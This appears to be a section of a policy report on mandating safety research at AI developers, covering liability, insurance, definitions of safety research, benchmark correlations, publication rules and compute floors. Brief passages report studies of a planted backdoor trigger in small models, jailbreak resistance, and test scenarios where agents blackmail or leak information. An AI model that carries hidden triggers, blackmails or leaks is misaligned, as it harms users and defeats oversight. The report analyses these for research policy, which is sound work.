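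Liability relies on a different incentive. A developer that has to pay for the harm its models do will want research that prevents it, and no official has to choose the topics. In the example, suppose A's and B's models each cause half of the harm to the public that the projects would prevent. Under full liability, A would gain $7.5 million from the shutdown research, made up of its original $3 million and $4.5 million in damages it would avoid. That is still less than the cost of the research. A would take into account the harm its own models do to the public, but liability would not reward it for making B's models safer.

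The other weakness of liability is that a company can't pay more than it has, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. A developer with $100 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage faces an expected bill of $1 billion, while the expected harm is $10 billion. It would therefore spend up to $1 billion on research to remove the risk, although spending up to $10 billion would be worthwhile for society. If the disaster would leave no working courts, the expected bill is zero. Liability will probably encourage research on frequent harms that victims can trace to a particular model, but little on the catastrophes that most worry supporters of a mandate.

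Compulsory insurance is meant to narrow this gap. Trout describes how insurers have sometimes audited their customers, enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. They have also underpriced risks to win business, and encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information. Trout therefore recommends a narrow requirement that a few large developers insure against catastrophes through a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). The law would bar them from using an insurer owned by just one of them.

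A single mutual that covered both developers' liabilities might fund research that A and B would not, because it and its owners would capture the spillovers. In the example, the $10 million shutdown project would save the mutual $9 million in claims and its owners another $6 million. The mutual would have good reason to study how accidents happen, how to measure a model's dangers and which precautions work. It would have less reason to study a disaster so large that claims would exceed its assets. It would also have to set prices for events that have never happened, so its early judgments about which research is worth funding could be badly wrong.

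A mandate can require research that all four alternatives tend to miss. This research studies risks too large or too distant for the work to earn a private return, and it is done on the newest models by people with full access to them. A mandate also applies to every developer at once, so none falls behind by complying. If a law made A and B share the cost of all three projects, each would pay $15 million and gain $21 million, and the public would gain another $23 million.

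Some people who agree that voluntary effort falls short would have the law limit capability research instead of requiring safety research. If a legislature could pass only one of the two, Gan's model of the race favours the limit. The chance of catastrophe in the model is 4.1% under a common limit on capability research, compared with 53.6% when every developer must give 25% of its compute to safety. Much of that difference comes from the assumption that half of safety learning needs only time, not dedicated compute. If safety knowledge comes mainly from experiments that somebody has to pay for, waiting achieves less and required research achieves more.

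A mandate may also fail to produce the particular research that justifies it. A and B would both gain from the package, but each would gain more if it could skip its $5 million share of the shutdown project and spend the money on improving its own product. If a law required each company to spend $15 million on "safety research" but let the companies decide what counted, each would have a strong incentive to do this.

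## Telling safety research from capability research

A regulator can enforce a minimum level of safety research only if it decides what counts. In California, Josh Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act would require major developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report the amount publicly and undergo independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). Companies would need a definition of safety research to calculate that amount, and verifiers would need one to check it.

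Companies would gain by stretching that definition. Suppose a developer with 100 units of research compute spends 4 on safety, and a new law sets the floor at 10. The developer can move 6 units out of capability research, which slows its next model, or relabel 6 units of existing work that might pass as safety research, which takes a few hours of paperwork. Even an honest company would have a lot of discretion. Anthropic's 6% estimate left out work that served safety and capability equally, but under a floor Anthropic would have a reason to include it.

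Some of the confusion between safety and capability research is unintentional. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safetywashing* that more capable models have fewer accidents but can do more harm in the wrong hands. Training a model to give answers that people prefer also tends to make it more capable, because people prefer competent assistants. The paper defines "safetywashing" as presenting work as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves a model's other properties. Some work is called safety research only because a safety team produced it. Companies also use the label to look responsible, and academics use it to win grants. A legal quota for safety research would give developers a stronger motive than any of these to mislabel their work.

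### Four possible tests

A law could define safety research by its purpose, its subject, its effects or its publication.

Under a purpose test, research counts if its documented aim at the outset is to prevent or reduce harm from AI models. Many researchers define their field in roughly this way. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls this broad definition "The Safety Conception" and argues that these researchers often work with a narrower idea in practice. A regulator would read project proposals and interview staff to determine the aim. An experiment that fails still counts, as it should, because the regulator judges the work before anyone knows the results. The test's weakness is that the developer writes the proposals.

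Under a subject test, research counts as safety research if it falls within an area on an official list, such as alignment, interpretability or evaluation. This is easier to check, but people would then argue over what belongs on the list. *What Is AI Safety?* describes a tendency to restrict the field to catastrophic risks from future systems. A list restricted in this way would exclude a study of how today's models discriminate between job applicants. By contrast, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes that when automated AI research becomes too risky, companies shift resources to making that research safer, either by improving the models or by making society more resilient. A list that broad might cover work on protecting hospital networks from AI-assisted attacks.

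Under an effect test, research counts if it improves safety by more than it improves capability. A regulator could compare the safety and capability of two copies of a model, one with the new technique and one without. This test comes closest to what legislators want, but the regulator needs a common scale for safety and capability. If a technique makes a model 5% more honest and 3% better at programming, somebody has to decide which gain is larger. The regulator also can't apply the test until the work is finished, and a well-designed experiment that found nothing would fail it.

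Under a publication test, research counts if the developer publishes the results and the code, so the regulator doesn't have to judge the content. This is the main idea behind the safety floor in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026).

### Where the tests disagree

The table applies each test to four pieces of research that a developer might want to count.

| Research | Purpose | Subject | Relative effect | Publication |
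|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new way to train a model from human feedback | Counts if the documented aim is alignment | Counts | Probably fails | Counts if the company shares the method |
| An interpretability finding that speeds up training | Counts | Counts | Probably fails | Counts if rivals get the speed-up too |
| A test of a model's skill at AI research | Counts if the aim is to warn of danger | Counts | No clear answer | Counts, but publishing may spoil the test |
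| An AI system built to do alignment research | Counts | Counts | Depends on how the company uses it | Counts if the company publishes the code and results |

Training from human feedback relies on people's ratings of a model's answers. Supporters call this alignment research because it concerns whether people can direct a model towards a goal, not how much the model can do. Critics reply that satisfying people's preferences is such a broad aim that it amounts to building a generally intelligent machine. Many of the preferences are about writing code and summarising documents, so some critics call this work "business alignment". A purpose or subject test would accept the work without settling this dispute. An effect test would probably exclude it, at least if the regulator relied on the standard benchmarks, where better scores mostly reflect greater capability.

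Suppose an interpretability team looks inside a model for signs of deception and notices that one part of the network learns much later than the rest. Fixing this cuts training time by a tenth. Excluding the whole project from the company's required safety research would be harsh, since the team set out to do safety research and mostly did. A better rule would count the work up to the discovery and exclude the engineering that turns it into a faster training method. The company would need records detailed enough to separate the two.

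A regulator can use a test of a model's skill at AI research to see whether the model may soon be able to build its successor. A capability team can use the same test to check whether its latest changes worked. Judging research by its effects doesn't help classify work on such a test, because writing the test doesn't by itself make a model safer or more capable. The sensible rule is to count designing the test as safety research, but not training models to do better on it. Publishing the questions has a particular drawback here, since any developer could train a model on them and make its score meaningless.

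AI systems built for alignment research are the hardest to classify, because they can usually do capability research too. If a law counted the whole cost of building such a system as safety research, a company could describe its next flagship model as an alignment researcher and meet the required minimum with a training run it had already planned. A law could avoid this by counting only the compute used to run the system on safety problems, not the compute used to train it.

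A determined developer could count all four as safety research under a purpose test or a subject test, so companies that want a broader definition have reason to prefer those two. An effect test is stricter only if regulators can measure effects reliably.

### What the Safetywashing study found

The best-known attempt at such measurement is a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. They tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability.

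The 2024 paper "Safetywashing" measures how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. It starts with the scores of dozens of language models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. It puts the scores on a common scale and uses principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that best separates the models. This combination captures about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models, and each model's value on it is its capability score. The paper then calculates the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

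| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising strong models | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday morality | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
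| Refusing harmful requests disguised by an automated attack | GCG | −28.4% |
| Not repeating a user's opinions back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so TruthfulQA correlated with capability more strongly than many capability benchmarks did. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability, which means a company could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model. The paper criticises Google DeepMind for reporting one such benchmark, a bias test with a correlation of 76.8%, as a measure of safety.

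The way a benchmark is scored can matter as much as its subject. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, root mean square calibration error, had only 20.1%. If a model assigns confidence *c* to its answers and is right with probability *p*, its Brier score is (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), where lower is better. The score tracks accuracy so closely because only the first term measures calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is always 100% confident and is right 90% of the time scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, which is better even though the model is worse calibrated. If a law rewarded good Brier scores, companies could comply by making their models more accurate.

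The study compared benchmarks across models, so it doesn't establish that half of safety research is really capability research. A regulator would need to know how a particular project changed a particular model. A technique that improves a model's TruthfulQA score without making it more knowledgeable is still a safety advance. The study also left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks.

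Readers raised another problem in the discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary by the study's authors. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so a correlation may reflect the industry's history and reveal little about the benchmark. Anyone who wanted a low correlation could also include more models with heavy safety training, so a regulator could not let a developer choose which models to compare. One of the authors agreed that the correlations don't prove causation, but called them a practical starting point for working out which problems will persist as models grow, which is a reasonable use for them.

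Later research confirms that each benchmark needs checking, but gives little reason to expect any particular correlation to last. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They also measured the models' general knowledge and their behavior on other tests. More knowledgeable models did better at ordinary customer service tasks (a correlation of +0.60), but worse in fictional scenarios that gave them a chance to blackmail someone or leak information (−0.44). They were hardly any better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards (+0.08). When the researchers expanded the sample to about 40 models, the correlation for the fictional scenarios weakened to −0.16 and the one for resisting jailbreaks rose to +0.34, although both changes could be due to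 chance.

Wang and colleagues also found that how closely a safety benchmark tracks capability can depend on how it is scored. In one of their benchmarks, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each was unsafe. Scores on a standard knowledge test correlated at +0.71 with accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but only +0.16 with accuracy on the safe ones. On the benchmark's official measure, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models. A company that needed a good score for legal reasons could exploit this flaw.

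Other recent results differ on whether more capable models are safer. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, reports that models better at following instructions generally behave more safely. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, found almost no gain in moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The capability score rose by 0.71 points, and the average score for avoiding harm fell by 0.09. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that several benchmarks have found more capable models easier to attack or more prone to misbehave on their own.

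Part of the disagreement is about what "safe" means. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that an evaluator may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-5 can help design a weapon and GPT-2 can't. Someone who cares about whether a model follows its developer's intentions might judge GPT-5 safer. Regulators could use correlations to decide which projects deserve a closer look, but a statute that made them the legal boundary would soon be out of date.

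### Requiring publication instead of classification

The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from capability research, because companies know far more about their research than any official does and "most research will probably be a mixture of safety and capabilities". The group therefore proposes that companies spend a minimum share of compute on safety research whose results and code they publish, or donate that compute to safety non-profits. An auditor would mainly check that the company had published the work.

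Suppose developer A from the earlier example has an idea for a $10 million experiment that would make training more efficient. If A keeps the result secret, it gains $30 million, mostly by winning customers from developer B. If A publishes, B adopts the method too, and A saves only $4 million on its own computing bill. A therefore makes $20 million if it runs the experiment on ordinary compute, but loses $6 million if it counts the compute towards the floor, because it must then publish the result. This leaves A no reason to disguise the experiment as safety research. If it tried anyway, outsiders could read the code and notice.

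This argument has a gap. The floor obliges A to spend $10 million on published work, so the cost doesn't affect which project it picks, and A picks the one that benefits it most. Research on factual errors would bring it $12 million and research on catching models that cheat $6 million, so it would choose either over publishing the efficiency experiment. Research on whether future models would resist shutdown would bring it only $3 million. If A had a spare efficiency idea and no ordinary compute free to test it, it would rather publish that than study shutdown.

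A publication rule therefore deters companies from hiding their most valuable capability research in the safety budget, but it doesn't make them study the risks that most need attention. It is also a weak deterrent when a finding mainly helps the company that made it, for example because it works only on that company's chips. A law could partly address these problems by adding a list of qualifying subjects. Auditors would still have to decide whether each project fit the list, but they could reject only the obvious misfits, because the publication rule would leave companies with less to gain from mislabelling.

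The main drawback of requiring companies to publish all the code behind their safety experiments is that they would avoid using the algorithms that give their newest models an advantage. Their researchers might have to work on older or simplified models, and a method for detecting deception that works there may fail on the models the companies actually sell. Stricter publication requirements reduce the risk of disguised capability research, but they may also make the safety research less relevant.

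Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, companies would publish all results by default, along with all code except for categories approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers who needed to withhold more could appeal to outside auditors, who would see the full records and make sure that any capability progress was still disclosed. The required minimum for safety research would start low enough that companies would do little harm if they used all of it for capability research, and would rise once the arrangement seemed to be producing safety research.

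These exceptions bring back some of the classification that the rule was meant to avoid. An auditor who reads a request to withhold 200 lines of code has to decide whether those lines contain a capability advance. But this is less work than classifying everything a company does, and it arises only when a company asks to withhold something. A harder problem is that some capability advances will come out of genuine safety research, and the rule requires companies to share those with everyone, including developers in other countries. If the scheme were purely American, the group would have companies publish only safety research, partly because publishing all AI research would give away more secrets to foreign competitors.

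The publication rule could also help exempt safety research from a cap on AI-run research, like the one proposed in California, without encouraging companies to relabel other work as safety. The group suggests, as one option, allowing AI-run safety research only on compute used for work whose results the company publishes.

The group thinks another design is competitive with its own. Companies would keep their safety research private, and auditors would check that the compute went to safety. The auditors would also estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models, and the regulator would adjust the floor to account for that gain. This design has the advantage of letting researchers work on the newest models with the company's best code. However, auditors would have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which the group thinks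 regulators will find very difficult, and forecast the commercial value of ideas that nobody has used yet. The company would know more than the auditors about both and would have a strong incentive to give a low estimate.

The size of these gains matters even if no company cheats. In its projections, the group assumes that safety research advances capability about a fifth as much as the same compute would if spent directly on capability research. Gan finds that a regulator who commits to a fixed safety share before knowing how safety research works loses little, unless the research also advances capability. In that case the rule may prove more or less burdensome than expected, so a law should let regulators revise the share as evidence comes in.

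For a first law, requiring companies to publish their safety research, with narrow exceptions, looks better than letting them keep it private and relying on estimates of capability gains, because errors would be easier to see. If companies publish trivial work, outside researchers can criticize it by name, but only the auditors would know if a private estimate was badly wrong. Private research would be a stronger option if auditors built a record of accurate estimates.

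### Small models for outside researchers

Published code is of limited use to academics who have no comparable model to run it on. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company Martian, proposes that every developer that releases a frontier model should also release a small "analog" of it. Outsiders could then do safety research without access to the large model, and no regulator would have to decide in advance which of their projects counted as safety research.

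The small model would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as the large one. It would have a similar architecture and the same training data and objectives, and the developer would finish it by distillation, training it to imitate the large model. The developer would have one to three months after releasing the large model to publish the small one's parameters, documentation, and enough detail for others to repeat the process. Its licence would let anybody use it for research.

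The proposal depends on whether findings from small models apply to large ones. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden trigger in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, so that a certain input made it misbehave. They found a change to the model's internal activity that suppressed the behaviour, then translated it for models of 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters with the same trigger. The trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 5%. In another experiment, researchers transferred similar changes from models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

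In these experiments, the larger model was at most eight times the size of the smaller one, but under the proposed cap the frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. Upadhyay and colleagues offer some evidence that models of different sizes represent concepts in similar ways, including a comparison of models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They acknowledge that the research is early and that some behaviours may appear only in the largest models.

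Small models may lack many of the behaviours that would justify a mandate. A small model might be useful for developing interpretability tools, because researchers can test with little compute whether a tool finds a flaw they planted. It would be poorly suited to studying whether a model can do AI research or sabotage its successor, since it probably couldn't do either. Outsiders might also conclude that a family of models is honest when the small one just isn't capable enough to deceive them.

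The paper estimates that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. This estimate is probably too low. With the same training data, training compute grows roughly in proportion to model size, so an analog within the cap would need 0.5% to 5% of the frontier model's training compute. Sharing data and infrastructure with the larger run, as the paper suggests, saves money on preparation but not much on chips. For a $100 million training run, the analog would cost between $500,000 and $5 million. Even $5 million is very small compared with what Anthropic spends on compute.

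Security and trade secrets are more serious objections. A distilled model carries some of the large model's skills and some clues about how the company trained it, and nobody can recall it after publication. The paper proposes that developers check the distilled model for dangerous abilities before release, which would help. Its proposal to filter the model's outputs would not help, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer can remove the filter. The paper also argues that openness is commercially harmless, because Meta released its Llama models without any measurable loss of revenue from selling access to models. But Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so its experience is weak evidence about what would happen to Anthropic or OpenAI.

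A company could also comply without giving outsiders much to find. Anyone can check that it has published a small model, but checking that the small model resembles the large one requires access to the company's records. A company worried about embarrassment could train the small model on cleaner data, and researchers would then miss the real product's flaws and study ones it doesn't have.

The proposal is still worth trying because it requires so little of developers and would let many more people work on interpretability. It would be more useful if developers also had to try the most promising outside methods on their large models and publish whether they worked. This would take more staff time than releasing the analog, but it would provide the missing evidence on how well findings transfer to models 20 or 200 times as large.

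## How much research to require

Once a law defines safety research, it has to set an amount. The best-known proposals range from 5% to a third, but they are hard to compare because some are shares of money and others are shares of compute.

### The proposed figures

The largest figure comes from a group of prominent academics including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on today's neural networks. Their 2023 paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend much more on making AI safe. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the 2023 version set a target of at least one-third of AI research and development (R&D) budgets for "safety and ethical use".

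The final version came out in *Science* in May 2024. The publisher's press release, Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, gave the target as "at least one-third of their budgets", which would include spending on sales and on serving customers. Gan reads the *Science* paper as asking for a third of AI R&D budgets, which is more plausible and matches the earlier version. That would mean spending one dollar on safety and ethical use for every two dollars on other AI research. But "ethical use" is broad, so a company could count work on privacy or discrimination and spend much less than a third on catastrophic risks.

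Josh Becker's Californian proposal of October 2026 would also set a percentage, but KALW's report on it didn't give the figure or say what it would be a percentage of. KALW described the bill as already introduced in the article's text but as still to come in the headline. The headline is probably right, since the legislature does not return until 7 December, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Becker compared AI to an aeroplane with a 10% chance of crashing, which is a reason to do more research but doesn't help anyone choose a percentage.

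The AI Futures Project has the most detailed proposal. Companies would start by giving about 5% of their compute to safety research, under the publication rule described earlier. If that worked, the minimum would rise to perhaps 25%. A second rule would reserve at least 70% of compute for outside customers, leaving 5% for capability research.

The customer minimum is meant to slow capability research and the safety floor to produce knowledge. A customer minimum of 100% would amount to a pause. Companies could weaken the rule by having customers generate training data for them, so they would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

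The group offers all these figures as examples. It worked out all its proposals in "the better part of a week" and called them tentative, so nobody should treat 25% as a calculated figure.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

The amount of research a percentage requires depends on what it is a percentage of. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to safety research over four years. As the company acquired more compute, the pledged amount would fall below 20% of its total.

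Suppose a developer has 1 unit of compute in the first year and reserves a fifth of that amount for safety in each of four years. If its total compute grows 2.5-fold each year, it has 2.5 units in the second year, 6.25 in the third and about 15.6 in the fourth, or about 25.4 over the whole period. Safety gets 0.2 units a year, or 0.8 in total.

0.8 ÷ 25.4 ≈ 3%

In the fourth year alone, safety gets 1.3%. The calculation assumes that new chips arrive once a year. If they arrive continuously, the four-year share is about 2%. Some developers grow faster. Gan notes that Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026. At fourfold growth, the same reserve would be less than 1% of the total.

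A fifth of each year's compute would come to 5.1 units, more than six times as much. A law should therefore use current compute, measured every quarter or so. Past compute is easier to audit because the number is already fixed, but a floor based on it shrinks as a share of total compute as the company grows. If the floor were based on forecasts of future compute, a company could win praise for pledging a share of chips that it never buys.

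The next choice is whether to count all compute or only research compute. The table applies several rules to a developer with 100 units of compute, of which 45 serve customers, 50 go to capability research and 5 go to safety research. The calculation for the first rule assumes that the developer's compute has grown 2.5-fold a year.

| Rule | Safety compute required | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|---|
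| A fifth of the compute held three years ago | 1.3 | None |
| 5% of all compute | 5 | None |
| A third of R&D compute, with the extra taken from capability research | 18.3 | 13.3 |
| A third of R&D compute, with the extra taken from customers | 25 | 20 |
| 25% of all compute | 25 | 20 |

A third of R&D compute can mean two different amounts, depending on whether the safety compute comes from existing R&D or from serving customers. If capability research now uses all 50 units of R&D compute, moving a third of them to safety gives it about 17. If capability research keeps its 50 units and the safety compute comes from serving customers, safety needs 25 units to be a third of the new total of 75.

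A floor based on R&D compute also changes when a company shifts compute between R&D and other uses. Gan collects estimates that R&D made up about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. A floor of one-third of R&D compute would have fallen from 25% of the company's compute spending to about 17% without any change in the law. This may be reasonable, since a company that does less research probably creates fewer new dangers. But a company could also lower its floor by reclassifying some research as customer service.

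A law also has to specify whether it counts the compute a company owns or the compute it uses. The research group Epoch AI distinguishes the two in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), because some developers mainly rent their compute from cloud companies. If a developer owned 10 units and rented 90, a 10% floor would require 1 unit of safety research if it applied to the compute the developer owned, and 10 if it applied to all the compute it used. For cloud companies, a floor based on ownership would include chips that other firms use. Counting the compute each company uses is fairer to both developers that rent and cloud companies.

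A floor measured in money would cover salaries and grants as well as chips, so a company would get credit for theoretical work that needs people but little compute. But it is easier to manipulate when a company makes its own chips or gets them from a parent company, because the company can choose how much to charge its safety budget for them. A compute floor avoids this, but could tempt a company to run large, low-value experiments just to use up the required hours.

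### Why headcount is a poor measure

Staff numbers used to be a reasonable guide to how much research a company did, but they become less useful as AI systems do more of the work. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to do all AI research by 2028. METR, an independent evaluator, has a simple forecast in which AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

Suppose the law requires developers to assign 10% of their research staff to safety, and a developer with 100 researchers assigns 10. Each capability researcher directs 20 AI agents, but each safety researcher has enough compute for only one. If an agent does as much work as a person, the safety team does 20 units of work (10 by people and 10 by agents) and the capability team does 1,890 (90 by people and 1,800 by agents). The developer complies with the law, although safety gets only about 1% of its research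 effort.

A compute floor would catch this, because the agents run on chips. Headcount shouldn't be the main requirement, but it could still be worth reporting, since a company with plenty of safety compute and almost nobody to check the agents' results would also be worrying.

### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

Unless a developer buys more chips, extra compute for safety research has to come from customers or from capability research. Gan's model of a single developer compares these two sources. If the developer goes at full speed, the model covers the same 18 months as Gan's model of the race, up to the point where AI outperforms top human experts. Capability research starts with 50% of compute, safety research with 5% and customers with 45%, as in the table above. Total compute doubles every six months.

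The pace of capability research is

pace = φ(F) × √(x × K)

where *K* is total compute, *x* is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(*F*) is how productive researchers are when they use a model of capability *F*. This productivity rises tenfold by the end. The square root builds in diminishing returns. If the developer halves *x*, the pace falls to 1/√2, or 71%, of what it was, not to half.

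Halving capability research delays the end by 4.1 months, from month 18 to month 22.1. The delay would be 7.5 months if compute did not grow. Because compute doubles every six months, its square root doubles every 12 months, and the research a developer can accumulate by month t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1, which is 1.83 at month 18. At 71% of the pace, the developer has to wait until this quantity reaches 1.83 × √2, or 2.59, which happens in month 22.1.

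The same equation gives a rough estimate of the delay from each proposed floor. Meeting the one-third target entirely from capability research would delay the end by about 1.8 months, and a 25% share of all compute would delay it by about 3 months. Adding the AI Futures Project's 70% customer minimum raises the delay from about 3 months to about 10, even after allowing for the capability gains from safety research.

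Taking compute from capability research delays better models, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up. At the allocation where Gan compares the two, a unit of compute taken from capability research therefore reduces danger 25% more than a unit taken from customers. But the delay makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that become free when capability research is finished.

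The better source depends on how many of those chips customers can use. Customers would have 45% of all compute after the end if they could use none of the chips and 95% if they could use all of them. The earlier break-even figure, 37% of the chips, corresponds to a customer share of 63.5%. Below that share, capability research should contribute too.

This threshold is too sensitive to write into law. It rises to 97% if capability research starts with 65% of compute, and falls to 38% if safety research is only a tenth as productive. Reasonable-looking assumptions about how quickly extra compute becomes less valuable to customers put it anywhere from 43% to above 100%. Above 100%, capability research should contribute whatever customers can use. Gan favoured taking compute from Anthropic's capability research on the basis of the company's 2026 accounts, but these are also inconclusive. At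 least 73% of compute spending did not go to paying customers, but that figure includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the true research share could be low enough to reverse Gan's conclusion.

### What the modelled reductions in risk depend on

In the main scenario, Gan allows safety research to take away 11.5% of the service customers would have received during the 18 months. If the developer gives safety a constant share of compute, that share can be 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. The chance falls further if the developer does more of the safety research early. The best schedule gives safety more than a third of all compute at first, then lowers its share step by step to 5% by the halfway point in capability. This schedule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51%, the figure mentioned earlier, and a very similar policy lowers it from 25%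 to 14% in the less dangerous scenario.

The policy removes about half the danger in both scenarios, although the chance of catastrophe falls by different amounts. The model adds up the danger over the whole period into a total *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). In the more dangerous scenario, the chance falls from 75% to 51%, which means *H* falls from 1.39 to 0.71. In the less dangerous scenario, *H* falls from 0.29 to 0.15.

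That half depends on several assumptions. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the 75% risk to 40%, which is Gan's interpretation of a judgement by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that safety knowledge never becomes less useful as models grow more capable, that all danger ends after the 18 months, that the developer obeys the rule, and that the regulator can see how the developer uses its compute.

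The results get much worse when some of these assumptions fail. If safety research is only a quarter as productive, a constant safety share of 14.5% lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 97.9% to 96.8%. If danger continues at full strength after the end and falls only as safety knowledge grows, the same share leaves the chance at 99.3%. Both starting points are higher than 75% because Gan keeps the underlying dangers the same while making the other assumptions less favourable. The model is more useful for showing what the case for a floor depends on than for predicting how much good a floor would do.

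The AI Futures Project and Gan disagree about timing. The AI Futures Project would start with a small minimum requirement and raise it, because it wants to test the publication rule before much depends on it and thinks time is more valuable later, when smarter AI systems can help with alignment. In Gan's model, the best schedule starts high and falls, because early knowledge protects against all the danger still to come and compute is less valuable to customers at the beginning.

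Whether safety compute should rise or fall relative to customer compute depends on how much more productive safety research becomes as models improve. Gan calculates that a rising ratio could be best only if that productivity grew more than 3.16-fold during the 18 months. That is a large increase, but Gan already assumes that AI makes capability research ten times as productive. A rising floor makes sense if safety research will benefit nearly as much, but if most of the useful work is slow and conceptual, developers should do more of it now.

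### What society should be willing to pay

Economists have also asked how much the reduction in risk is worth. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that US government agencies place on an average American life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3% from Covid-19.

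How much to spend also depends on whether spending works. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. If *s* is the share they spend on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones's rough calculation uses an effectiveness of 0.01, a 1% risk, and a remaining life worth 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP to reduce the risk.

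Optimal spending is higher in the full model. In the main case, the chance of extinction at the end of ten years is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. The average across many combinations of assumptions is above 8%, and Jones finds that at least 1% is justified in most of them, even if future generations count for nothing. Spending nothing is best when the risk is low and the available research is ineffective.

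*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid catastrophe, even if the probability is as low as estimated by Yann LeCun, a well-known AI researcher who thinks the danger is very small. But that is the price of removing the risk completely, which no research programme can guarantee. Jones's figures are more useful for policy because they allow for spending that only partly works.

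One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year. That is about 16 times Anthropic's annual compute spending at its rate for the first half of 2026, and about 400 times the rough estimate given earlier for its safety compute. Even one company's entire research budget would fall far short of it. Jones's figure covers everything society might do about AI risk, which could include public grants and defences against engineered diseases as well as research by developers.

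The estimate therefore supports spending much more than is spent now, provided the spending improves safety somewhat. It doesn't show that developers should pay for all of it or that they could use the money well. Jones also has to assume how effective the spending is, which nobody has measured.

### Objections to a fixed percentage

Critics of a floor can fairly object that no evidence supports one percentage over another. Even with all its assumptions, Gan's model has no obvious point at which to stop raising safety's share. The table gives the results when safety takes a constant share of compute and all the extra compute for safety comes from what customers would have used.

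| Safety research | Customers | Modelled chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 75% |
| 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| 30.7% | 19.3% | 41% |
| 45.7% | 4.3% | 31% |

Each extra percentage point of compute devoted to safety research adds less benefit than the one before, but the benefit never suddenly stops. The right requirement depends on how much service people are willing to give up, which is a political judgement.

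Governments often have to choose numbers without exact evidence, so they could still set a floor, but the lack of evidence favours starting low and revising. A floor of 5% of all compute would be slightly above the roughly 4% estimated earlier for Anthropic, the company with the most published safety papers. It would probably require every major developer to do a little more, and would do little harm if it turned out to be a mistake. A floor of a third of R&D compute would require Anthropic to raise its safety share more than fivefold. The company might eventually use that much well, but probably not in the first year.

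Another problem is that the same percentage affects companies very differently. Suppose one developer uses 80 units of compute for customers, 18 for capability research and 2 for safety research, while a second uses 30, 66 and 4. A floor of 25% of all compute would require the first developer to add 23 units of safety research, more than it spends on all its capability research. The second developer, which does far more to advance frontier capabilities, would have to add 21, about a third of its capability research.

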